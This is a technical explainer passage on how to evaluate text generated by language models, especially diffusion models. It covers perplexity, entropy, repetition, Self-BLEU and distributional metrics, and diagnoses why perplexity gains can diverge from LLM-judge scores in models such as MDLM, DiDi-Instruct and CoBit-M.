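Chatbot developers had already seen quality improve while held-out perplexity got worse. In *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. As training continued, perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse, normally a sign of overfitting, but ChatGPT's ratings of the model's own answers improved. The researchers therefore chose the final version by hand, using 50 held-out examples, instead of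 relying on perplexity.

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) had reported the same pattern with human raters in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. Their models' held-out loss showed overfitting after one pass through the training examples, but further passes still improved human ratings.

A likely explanation is that repeated training on a few examples makes a model overconfident. Held-out perplexity then rises sharply when the text contains a word the model gave a low probability, even if the model's preferred word would have been just as good. Meanwhile, the model may be learning the format and tone that readers want. The effect resembles sharpening, although additional training changes much more than confidence.

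### Rewarding the probability of a reference text

Developers can turn held-out perplexity into a training reward by asking how probable a good reference text becomes after the model has done some work. The model reads a prompt $x$ and writes some reasoning or a draft, $z$. The reward depends on

$$\ln P(\text{reference text} \mid x, z)$$

To raise this value, the model has to write a $z$ that helps to predict the reference.

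OPERA, the creative-writing method by Jiang and colleagues that beat a rubric reward on four benchmarks, combines two rewards of this kind. The first ranks 16 outputs for the same prompt by how probable each makes the reference. An output that ranks above 12 of the other 15 gets 12/15, or 0.8. The second counts the reasoning steps that contain a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and make the reference more probable. For $k$ such steps, the reward is $\tanh(k/2)$, which is 0.46 for one step and 0.96 for four, so further steps add little. The ranking has a weight of 0.3 and the count 0.7.

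Jiang and colleagues also trained models with each reward alone. The table shows how much each run changed the scores relative to the fine-tuned model it started from.

| Reward | HelloBench, text completion | HelloBench, guided writing | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | −6.18 | +3.10 | −0.45 | −0.23 |
| Ranking and step count | +0.21 | +7.83 | +0.97 | +1.56 |
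| Ranking only | +0.22 | −0.33 | −0.63 | +0.52 |
| Step count only | −5.01 | +4.64 | −3.36 | +0.38 |

The ranking is the simplest version of the idea, and on its own it barely changed the scores. It scored higher than the rubric on two of the four benchmarks and lower on the other two. Outscoring the rubric on all four therefore depends on combining the two rewards, with the larger weight on a count of particular reasoning phrases.

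The differences are also uncertain. Three of the four gains over the rubric are smaller than one standard deviation of the combined method's score. The fourth, a gain of 1.79 points on WritingBench, is about three standard deviations. The rubric run graded each output separately, so it doesn't show how the method would compare with pairwise judging, which worked much better in the story experiment by Motwani and colleagues.

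Jiang and colleagues designed their reward to avoid the biases of LLM judges, but LLM judges produced all the writing scores: GPT-4o for HelloBench, Claude 3.7 for WritingBench, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-4.1 for Creative Writing V3. They also used GPT-4o to check the reward. On 50 prompts with eight outputs each, the reward's ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with GPT-4o's scores. The results show that models can score well with LLM judges without training on a judge's verdicts, but there are no human ratings to show that the stories are better.

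In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Alexander Gurung and Mirella Lapata (2025) trained a model to plan the next chapter of a book and rewarded it when the plan made the author's actual chapter more predictable. A separate story generator then wrote chapters from the plans. In pairwise comparisons, readers preferred these chapters on almost every criterion to those based on plans from an untrained model or one fine-tuned without the reward. This is the most direct evidence that the probability of a human text can be a useful reward for creative writing, although the study didn't compare it with a judge-based reward.

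The idea has also worked for questions with known answers. In *RLPR* (2025), Tianyu Yu and colleagues rewarded reasoning that made the correct answer more probable. Across seven benchmarks, their model scored an average of 1.6 points higher than one trained with a separate model that checked the answers. This reward suits short factual answers better than stories, because there are few other correct ways to write a short factual answer. A story can be excellent and still make the reference no more probable, for example by taking the plot in a different direction.

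## How can one tell what a disagreement between the two scores means?

If perplexity improves a lot but an LLM judge's score improves only a little, the cause could be repetitive text, a judge too noisy to detect an improvement, or something else. The usual remedy, adding unigram entropy, doesn't distinguish between these causes because it is also an average over individual texts.

### Why another per-text score isn't enough

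Researchers can calculate some scores, such as the scorer's loss per token and the unigram entropy, from one text at a time, then average each over a generator's texts to get its result. Amin and colleagues prove that, for any two such scores, a generator with at most two different outputs can reach any best possible trade-off between the averages, meaning one where neither can improve without the other getting worse.

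The proof represents every possible text as a point, with one score on each axis. A generator's average scores give a weighted mean of these points, which lies inside the polygon they span or on its boundary. A point in the interior can't be a best trade-off, because a small move would improve both scores, so the best trade-offs lie on the boundary. Each side of the polygon joins two texts, and a generator can reach any point on that side by mixing those two texts in the right proportion.

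Suppose a developer wants the lowest perplexity with an average entropy of at least 5.4 nats, and only three texts exist:

| Text | Loss per token (nats) | Unigram entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| B | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| C | 2.5 | 5.4 |

Always writing C meets the requirement with a perplexity of $e^{2.5}$, or 12.2. Writing A half the time and B the other half gives the same entropy with a loss of 2.2 nats, or a perplexity of 9.0. Adding thousands of other texts might change which pair is best, but two would still be enough.

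*Open CDLM* has a related result that covers all pairs of averages, including ordinary ones. For any generator whose texts all have the same length, some generator that uses at most three of those texts has exactly the same perplexity and average unigram entropy. The probabilities of the texts must satisfy three linear equations, because they must add up to 1 and give the required average loss and average entropy. If the generator uses four or more texts, there are more unknowns than equations, so one can always shift probability between texts without changing any of the three totals. Shifting until one text's probability reaches zero removes that text, and repeating this leaves at most three.

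The three-text generator has a joint entropy of at most $\ln 3$, or 1.1 nats per text, however varied the original was. Scoring more samples only measures the same two averages more precisely, so it doesn't help. The equal lengths matter because perplexity divides the total loss by the total number of tokens, so with varying lengths a third average has to match as well.

By the same arguments, with $k$ per-text scores, $k$ texts are enough for any best trade-off and $k+1$ for any set of averages. Adding a judge's grade for each text to perplexity and entropy therefore raises the number of texts needed to only three and four, respectively. Real models don't collapse this far, but you couldn't tell from these averages if they did.

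### Five degraded collections that beat human text

*Open CDLM* damaged human text in five ways to see which scores respond to which faults. Each collection contains 1,024 OpenWebText texts of 1,024 tokens each, scored with GPT-2 Large.

| Collection | Perplexity | Unigram entropy | Pooled-entropy gap | MAUVE | KTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered human text | 14.91 | 5.44 | 2.08 | 0.962 | 0.000 |
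| One passage copied 1,024 times | 6.43 | 5.74 | 0.00 | 0.004 | 1.020 |
| Each text repeats its own passage | 4.62 | 5.26 | 2.44 | 0.052 | 0.246 |
| Unrelated, predictable passages joined together | 11.42 | 5.58 | 1.93 | 0.826 | 0.043 |
| One article with names and numbers changed | 5.54 | 5.24 | 0.21 | 0.004 | 0.939 |
| Mixture of repetitive and stitched texts | 11.37 | 5.44 | 2.09 | 0.639 | 0.029 |

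All five have better perplexity than the unaltered text, and their entropies would look normal in a paper. The mixture combines repetitive texts, which have low entropy, with stitched texts, which have high entropy, so its average entropy is within 0.01 nats of that of human text.

The last three columns compare texts with each other. The pooled-entropy gap is the unigram entropy of the whole collection minus the average entropy of the single texts. It falls to zero when every text uses the same words in the same proportions, so it detects the copied passage and the reworded article. But repetition within texts raises it, and it doesn't detect the mixture.

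MAUVE and KTD (Kernel Text Discrepancy) are distributional metrics. MAUVE converts each text into a vector with GPT-2, sorts the vectors into clusters and checks whether human and generated texts fill the clusters in similar proportions. Its best score is 1. KTD measures how much more similar texts are to others in their own collection than to those in the other collection, and is near 0 when the collections match. Both scores change in response to all five faults, although KTD changes very little for the mixture.

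### Comparing models at the same entropy

Pynadath, Shi and Zhang designed a remedy that still uses perplexity and unigram entropy, but measures them at a range of temperatures instead of just one. The researcher plots perplexity against entropy to get a curve called the model's generative frontier, and can then compare two models where their entropies match.

Pynadath and colleagues show why comparing models at a single temperature can mislead. They compared MDLM with two other diffusion models, Duo and CANDI, at three combinations of temperatures between 0.875 and 1. The perplexity rankings reversed from one combination to another. They describe the entropies as reasonable and within about 0.3 nats of one another, but some differed by more. With 8 steps, one combination gave an entropy of 5.89 for MDLM and 5.07 for Duo, both outside the range of most human texts.

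The case for frontiers rests on the decomposition of perplexity into joint entropy and divergence from the scorer:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, R) = L \ln(\text{generative perplexity}) - H(G)$$

Of two generators, the one closer to the scorer's distribution is the one with higher joint entropy if their perplexities are equal, or the one with lower perplexity if their joint entropies are equal. A model that has lower perplexity than another at every entropy is therefore closer at every entropy.

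The frontiers of two models can also cross, in which case neither is simply better. When Pynadath and colleagues matched the models to the entropy of human text, Duo had the best perplexity, but when they matched them to the perplexity of human text (17.5), CANDI had the highest entropy.

The method assumes that the scorer is a good substitute for human text, that measured perplexities rank the generators' average losses correctly, and that unigram entropy ranks generators in the same order as joint entropy. Pynadath and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that unigram entropy approximates the average variety of tokens at each position. Periodic-400 is an obvious exception because it always writes the same text.

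The figures that Amin and colleagues published for MDLM and the distilled model DiDi-Instruct suggest that the assumption can also fail for trained models. The table compares sharpened MDLM with unsharpened DiDi-Instruct. The perplexities come from GPT-2 Large, and the default GroupEval judge graded the same texts.

| Steps | Perplexity, MDLM / DiDi | Unigram entropy, MDLM / DiDi | Judged quality, MDLM / DiDi | Judged diversity, MDLM / DiDi |
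|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 103.6 / 71.6 | 5.36 / 5.43 | 4.34 / 3.77 | 6.61 / 4.27 |
| 64 | 44.5 / 37.3 | 5.30 / 5.37 | 4.64 / 4.09 | 9.24 / 5.27 |
| 256 | 30.1 / 30.9 | 5.15 / 5.33 | 5.41 / 4.20 | 9.27 / 6.59 |

At 16 and 64 steps, DiDi has lower perplexity and higher entropy than MDLM, so by the frontier argument its distribution should be closer to the scorer's. At 256 steps, the perplexities are almost equal and DiDi again has higher entropy. Yet the judge rated MDLM's text better and much more varied at all three step counts. The quality differences may be partly noise, since each setting has only 40 texts, but the diversity differences are large. DiDi's unigram entropy probably overstates its joint entropy. Even if it didn't, the divergence in the formula barely penalises a generator for the texts it leaves out.

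Frontiers show when one model at a low temperature is being compared with another at a high one. They can't show whether lowering the temperature improves a particular model, because the original and lower settings both lie on that model's own curve.

### Using a second scorer

If a generator has adapted to the quirks of GPT-2, its advantage should shrink under a different scorer. Amin and colleagues therefore scored the MDLM and DiDi texts with both GPT-2 Large and Qwen3-8B-Base. They also compared the loss per byte, because the two scorers divide text into different tokens.

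The two scorers ranked the sixteen combinations of model, sampler and step count almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Both always gave DiDi better scores than MDLM, so neither reflected the judge's lower ratings of DiDi for variety and, in most comparisons, for quality.

Agreement between scorers is good evidence that a gain doesn't depend on GPT-2's training data or vocabulary, but weak evidence of quality. Autoregressive models tend to assign high probability to repeated passages, so a second scorer of the same type can't correct for this bias.

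### Checking for repetition within texts

Counting repeated phrases is a more direct check. In *RangeSWA*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how often four-word sequences repeated (the four-gram repetition rate), alongside perplexity and entropy. They wanted the ELF models, which were trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, to write up to 8,192. Sliding-window attention, an existing approach, lets each position use only nearby text. RangeSWA adds summaries and selected passages from further away.

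Five of their results for texts of 8,192 tokens show how the measures can diverge:

| Model and method | Perplexity | Unigram entropy | Four-gram repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF-B, sliding window | 153.6 | 5.56 | 2.8% |
| ELF-B, RangeSWA | 18.4 | 5.63 | 6.2% |
| ELF-M, sliding window | 165.9 | 6.50 | 7.7% |
| ELF-M, RangeSWA | 32.1 | 6.21 | 1.2% |
| ELF-M, ordinary attention | 3.8 | 0.80 | 95.1% |

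For ELF-B, RangeSWA lowered perplexity more than eightfold and slightly raised entropy, but it also more than doubled repetition. The pattern held when Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds. For ELF-M, the same method lowered both perplexity and repetition. A reader who saw only perplexity and entropy would have no reason to suspect that repetition had changed in opposite directions.

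The increase for ELF-B doesn't prove that its text got worse. Text with a perplexity of 154 may contain few repeated phrases because it contains few sensible phrases. Random words, for example, would have a repetition rate near zero. The repetition rate can also miss extreme cases. When Guo and colleagues altered how ELF-B encodes positions, one set of 8,192-token texts had a repetition rate of only 15.3% but an entropy of 0.55, far too low for normal writing. Entropy and repetition are therefore more informative together, and both need to be compared with human text of the same length.

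### Checking for variety across texts

Franca and Tong relate position-wise entropy, the variation between texts at each position, to joint entropy as follows:

$$H(G) = L \, H_{\text{pos}} - T$$

The total correlation $T$ measures how strongly the positions in a text depend on one another. It is never negative, so $L\,H_{\text{pos}}$ is an upper limit on joint entropy. A very low $L\,H_{\text{pos}}$ therefore proves that a generator has collapsed, but a collapsed generator can also have a high value.

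For example, suppose a generator always writes the same page of 1,024 tokens but starts at a random point and wraps around at the end. Each position is equally likely to hold any of the page's tokens, so the position-wise entropy equals the page's unigram entropy, perhaps 5.5 nats. But the generator has at most 1,024 distinct outputs, so its joint entropy is at most 6.93 nats per text.

Total correlation, $T$, also explains why correcting perplexity with position-wise entropy doesn't work for Mirror. Over a whole text, the log of the corrected score is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, R) - T$, which improves whenever the positions become more dependent on each other, whether through grammar or copying. Franca and Tong therefore treat position-wise entropy mainly as a warning sign.

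Self-BLEU compares short word sequences across texts, so it would detect the generator that starts at a random point. It doesn't measure whether a text makes sense. Mirror, the sampler that copies a string of random tokens, has a Self-BLEU of 0.053, close to the 0.050 for human text. A low value isn't always good, either. SEDD, a trained diffusion model with a perplexity of 110, has a lower Self-BLEU than human text, at 0.037. Self-BLEU also wouldn't detect a generator that kept paraphrasing one story.

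### Comparing the collection with human writing

Distributional metrics measure whether the generator's output as a whole resembles human text, so both low variety and poor text can affect them. The table gives some of Franca and Tong's results for OpenWebText.

| Source | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | MAUVE (higher is better) | Energy distance (lower is better) | Compression divergence (lower is better) |
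|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 0.050 | 1.000 | 0.00 | |
| Autoregressive baseline | 35.3 | 0.047 | 0.925 | 0.41 | 0.113 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 0.051 | 0.896 | 0.43 | 0.080 |
| LangFlow | 37.0 | 0.049 | 0.818 | 0.21 | 0.179 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 0.044 | 0.827 | 0.81 | 0.117 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 0.545 | 0.307 | 2.39 | 0.456 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 11.19 | 0.479 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 28.60 | 3.972 |

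Energy distance, like KTD, is computed from distances between texts. It is twice the average distance between a human text and a generated one, minus the average distance between texts within each collection. If the two collections match, the result is zero.

Franca and Tong introduce the compression divergence, which compares human and generated text without using a neural network to represent them. They fit one compression program to human text and another to generated text, then measure how many extra bits per byte each program needs for the other collection. If the program fitted to generated text compresses human text badly, the generator is missing patterns that people use. Poor compression in the other direction means the generator is writing things that people don't. The programs use a limited stretch of preceding text, so this metric mostly detects local patterns and could miss an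 essay that contradicts itself.

The top-ranked trained model differs between these metrics. The autoregressive baseline leads on MAUVE, LangFlow on energy distance and Plaid on compression divergence. The network used to represent the texts can affect the ranking more than the formula does. Franca and Tong found that several formulas gave nearly the same ranking when they used the same network, but changing the network moved ELF-M from second to ninth. Four metrics that use the same network are therefore closer to one independent measurement than to four.

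MAUVE is also insensitive to some obvious faults. In a test with 128-token texts, *Open CDLM* cut each human text into four blocks and put them in the wrong order. Perplexity rose from 26.0 to 49.6, but MAUVE fell only from 0.960 to 0.954. Doubling the spaces between words lowered MAUVE to 0.073 but improved perplexity to 14.3. Perplexity can thus detect disorder that MAUVE misses, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that perplexity is wrong.

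A score also depends on the metric's settings. When *Open CDLM* repeated 64 texts to make a collection of 512, MAUVE was 0.68 with 16 clusters, 0.20 with 32 and 0.02 with 64. A researcher who chose the number of clusters after seeing the results could make the same collapse look mild or severe.

Distributional metrics are weak at detecting rare failures. With a formula like KTD's, replacing a share $\varepsilon$ of good texts with bad ones produces only $\varepsilon^2$ times the discrepancy of a wholly bad collection. If 1% of texts are gibberish, the discrepancy is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if all of them were. A rare failure may also be missing from the sample, since a fault that affects one text in a thousand has a 60% chance of not appearing in 512 texts.

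### Testing the tests with nonsense

The training-free samplers are useful controls for testing a metric, because any sensible measure of quality should rank them last. On OpenWebText, MAUVE, energy distance and compression divergence all rank the four samplers below every trained model, whereas perplexity ranks Periodic-400 near the top.

A metric that rejects nonsense on one dataset can fail to do so on another. Franca and Tong also calculated a kernel metric related to KTD. On the news sentences of LM1B, it scores Mirror's copied random tokens at 0.407, which is better than the readable output of Duo (0.484) and MDLM (0.489). Rejecting nonsense is also only a minimum requirement, since a metric that does so can still rank trained models badly.

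### Judging groups and reading the text

Group judging can detect that several texts tell the same story in different words, which Self-BLEU can't. A generator with only two outputs can score at most 3.33 out of 10 for diversity on GroupEval, however good the two texts are.

The diversity score reaches its maximum too easily to show how much of human writing a generator covers. If a generator produces 1,000 equally common kinds of text, a group of eight texts has at least a 97% chance of containing eight different kinds, which earns the full 10 points. A generator with a million kinds would score about the same. Amin and colleagues also found that scores from different judges were less consistent for diversity than for quality. Across the ten MDLM settings in their first study, rank correlations between pairs of judges were 0.90 to 0.95 for quality but 0.48 to 0.90 for diversity.

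One check of the default judge's quality scores used tasks where a program can verify the answer. Two larger diffusion models attempted mathematics and programming problems, and the judge graded their solutions without seeing the correct answers or tests. On problems that only one of the models solved, the judge scored the correct solution about three points higher on average. The judge can therefore recognise large differences in quality, at least on such tasks, but this result doesn't show how well it detects small differences in unprompted prose.

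Human readers can notice faults that nobody thought to measure, such as the repeated chunks in DiDi's output. But to detect a loss of variety, they need to see several whole texts from the same generator together. Readers may also remember selectively, so what they suspect needs to be checked by counting. For DiDi, the natural count would be its repetition rate, which Amin and colleagues don't report.

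### Five explanations and how to separate them

The table lists five reasons why a generator might improve a lot in perplexity but only a little in judge score. More than one can apply to the same generator.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition within texts | The four-gram repetition rate rises, or readers find loops and copied passages | Repetition stays near the rate for human text of the same length |
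| Loss of variety across texts | Self-BLEU rises, group judging finds fewer kinds of text, and the collection moves away from human writing | These measures stay level or improve |
| A real but narrow gain in local fluency | Readers prefer short excerpts but not whole texts, and grammar improves without more repetition | Short excerpts are no better than before |
| A judge that is too coarse or noisy | Grading again or generating new texts changes the result by as much as the gain, or scores bunch at one end of the scale | The same judge reliably separates other settings that differ less in perplexity |
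| A fit to the scorer's habits | The gain shrinks under a scorer with different training data and vocabulary | The gain is about the same under an unrelated scorer |

The first and last explanations overlap, because assigning high probability to repeated text is itself a tendency of these scorers. The last row is for gains that depend on the particular scorer. A gain from repetition would usually remain under a different scorer, so detecting it requires the repetition check.

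### Sharpened MDLM: mostly a modest real gain

Sharpening lowered the perplexity of MDLM's text by a factor of 3.5 to 4.9 and its unigram entropy by 0.44 to 0.62 nats, while most judges rated the text only modestly better. The default judge rated the sharpened text both better and more diverse at every step count, yet anyone who treats falling entropy as a sign of collapse would have rejected the sharpened sampler each time.

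Whether entropy rises or falls means little without comparing it with human text, which averages 5.43 nats. At 16 steps, sharpening lowered entropy from 5.79 to 5.35, much closer to the human average. At 64 steps, it lowered entropy from 5.71 to 5.27, also closer to the average. At 1,024 steps, entropy fell from 5.63 to 5.01, which is further from the average and below the range of most human texts. Low entropy at that setting is a reason to check for repetition, but doesn't prove that the text is repetitive.

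Judge noise is probably not the main explanation. In the second study, the default judge's gain at 256 steps turned into a loss, but its other three gains changed by only about a tenth of a point or less. The judge is also not too coarse to register any improvement, since its score rose more with extra steps than with sharpening, even though the extra steps lowered perplexity less.

A close fit to GPT-2 in particular seems unlikely to be the main cause. When Amin and colleagues sharpened both models, DiDi's perplexity advantage over MDLM at 1,024 steps shrank from 3.3-fold to 1.5-fold under GPT-2 Large and from 3.6-fold to 1.6-fold under Qwen. The advantage therefore shrank by about the same factor with either scorer.

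A loss of variety is harder to rule out. *Open CDLM* reports a perplexity of 42.3 and an entropy of 5.28 for MDLM at 1,024 steps. These are close to the 42.5 and 5.33 that Amin and colleagues measured with 32-bit random numbers at a temperature of 1, so the benchmark's sampler was probably sharpened by accident. The benchmark's MDLM had a MAUVE of 0.640, compared with 0.827 for the unsharpened MDLM that Franca and Tong tested. This comparison is rough because the two groups' MAUVE scores nearly match for an autoregressive model (0.932 and 0.925) but not for Duo (0.855 and 0.609).

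The MDLM texts in that benchmark also had a smaller vocabulary than human text, with 27,687 distinct words compared with 42,590 in samples of about 705,000 words. They used fewer names (6.4% of words, compared with 10.9% in human text) and more pronouns (12.1%, compared with 7.5%). There are no matching counts for unsharpened MDLM, so sharpening may not be the only cause.

Texts can be judged more diverse even when their vocabulary is narrower, because GroupEval counts different subjects and structures among eight texts, while the vocabulary count falls when rare words and names disappear across a thousand. The evidence suggests that sharpening made typical MDLM texts somewhat better and probably made the whole collection less like human writing in its use of rare words.

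### DiDi-Instruct: probably repetition

The default judge never rated DiDi's text above MDLM's, even though DiDi had better perplexity. A coarse judge could explain a tie, but not a consistent lean towards the model with worse perplexity. DiDi's better perplexity is also unlikely to come from fitting GPT-2 in particular, because the two scorers agreed closely.

The repeated chunks of sensible text point to repetition within texts. DiDi's unigram entropy of 5.3 to 5.4 nats with the standard sampler is consistent with this, because repeating a long, varied passage hardly changes how often each word appears. In the degraded collection where each text repeats its own passage, entropy was 5.26 nats even though perplexity had fallen to 4.62.

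There may also be less variety across texts. The default judge always gave DiDi lower diversity scores than MDLM, but the difference was smaller with Luna as the judge. With the standard samplers, Luna gave DiDi diversity scores of 8.4 to 9.7 and MDLM 8.8 to 9.9, although these came from separate runs. Luna also described most of DiDi's texts as mixtures of several kinds, which makes sorting them unreliable. Calculating self-BLEU and a repetition rate for the 40 texts per setting would take little computation and would help separate the two explanations.

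DiDi may also have a real but narrow advantage at 16 steps with the standard samplers, where Luna and Terra both scored it above MDLM. Showing readers short excerpts and whole texts separately would test whether that advantage is limited to local fluency.

### CoBit-M: a loss of variety that both scores missed

Agreement between perplexity and an LLM judge doesn't prove quality. CoBit-M scored well on both, and Franca and Tong found its problem only when they compared its texts with each other and with human writing.

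The model's normal unigram entropy gives no sign of severe word repetition within its texts, but its Self-BLEU is eleven times that of human text. Plaid has almost the same perplexity, yet its Self-BLEU is close to the human value and its distributional scores are much better. Low perplexity therefore doesn't require this loss of variety, and a developer choosing between the two models by perplexity would have picked the collapsed one.

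Adding sampling steps helps to distinguish a loss of variety across texts from repetition within each text. With more steps, both CoBit-M and ELF-B reach a perplexity below that of human text, so they would look alike on a chart of perplexity against steps. Their energy distance from human text also grows. But CoBit-M's Self-BLEU rises, which points to a loss of variety, while ELF-B's unigram entropy falls, which points to repetition.
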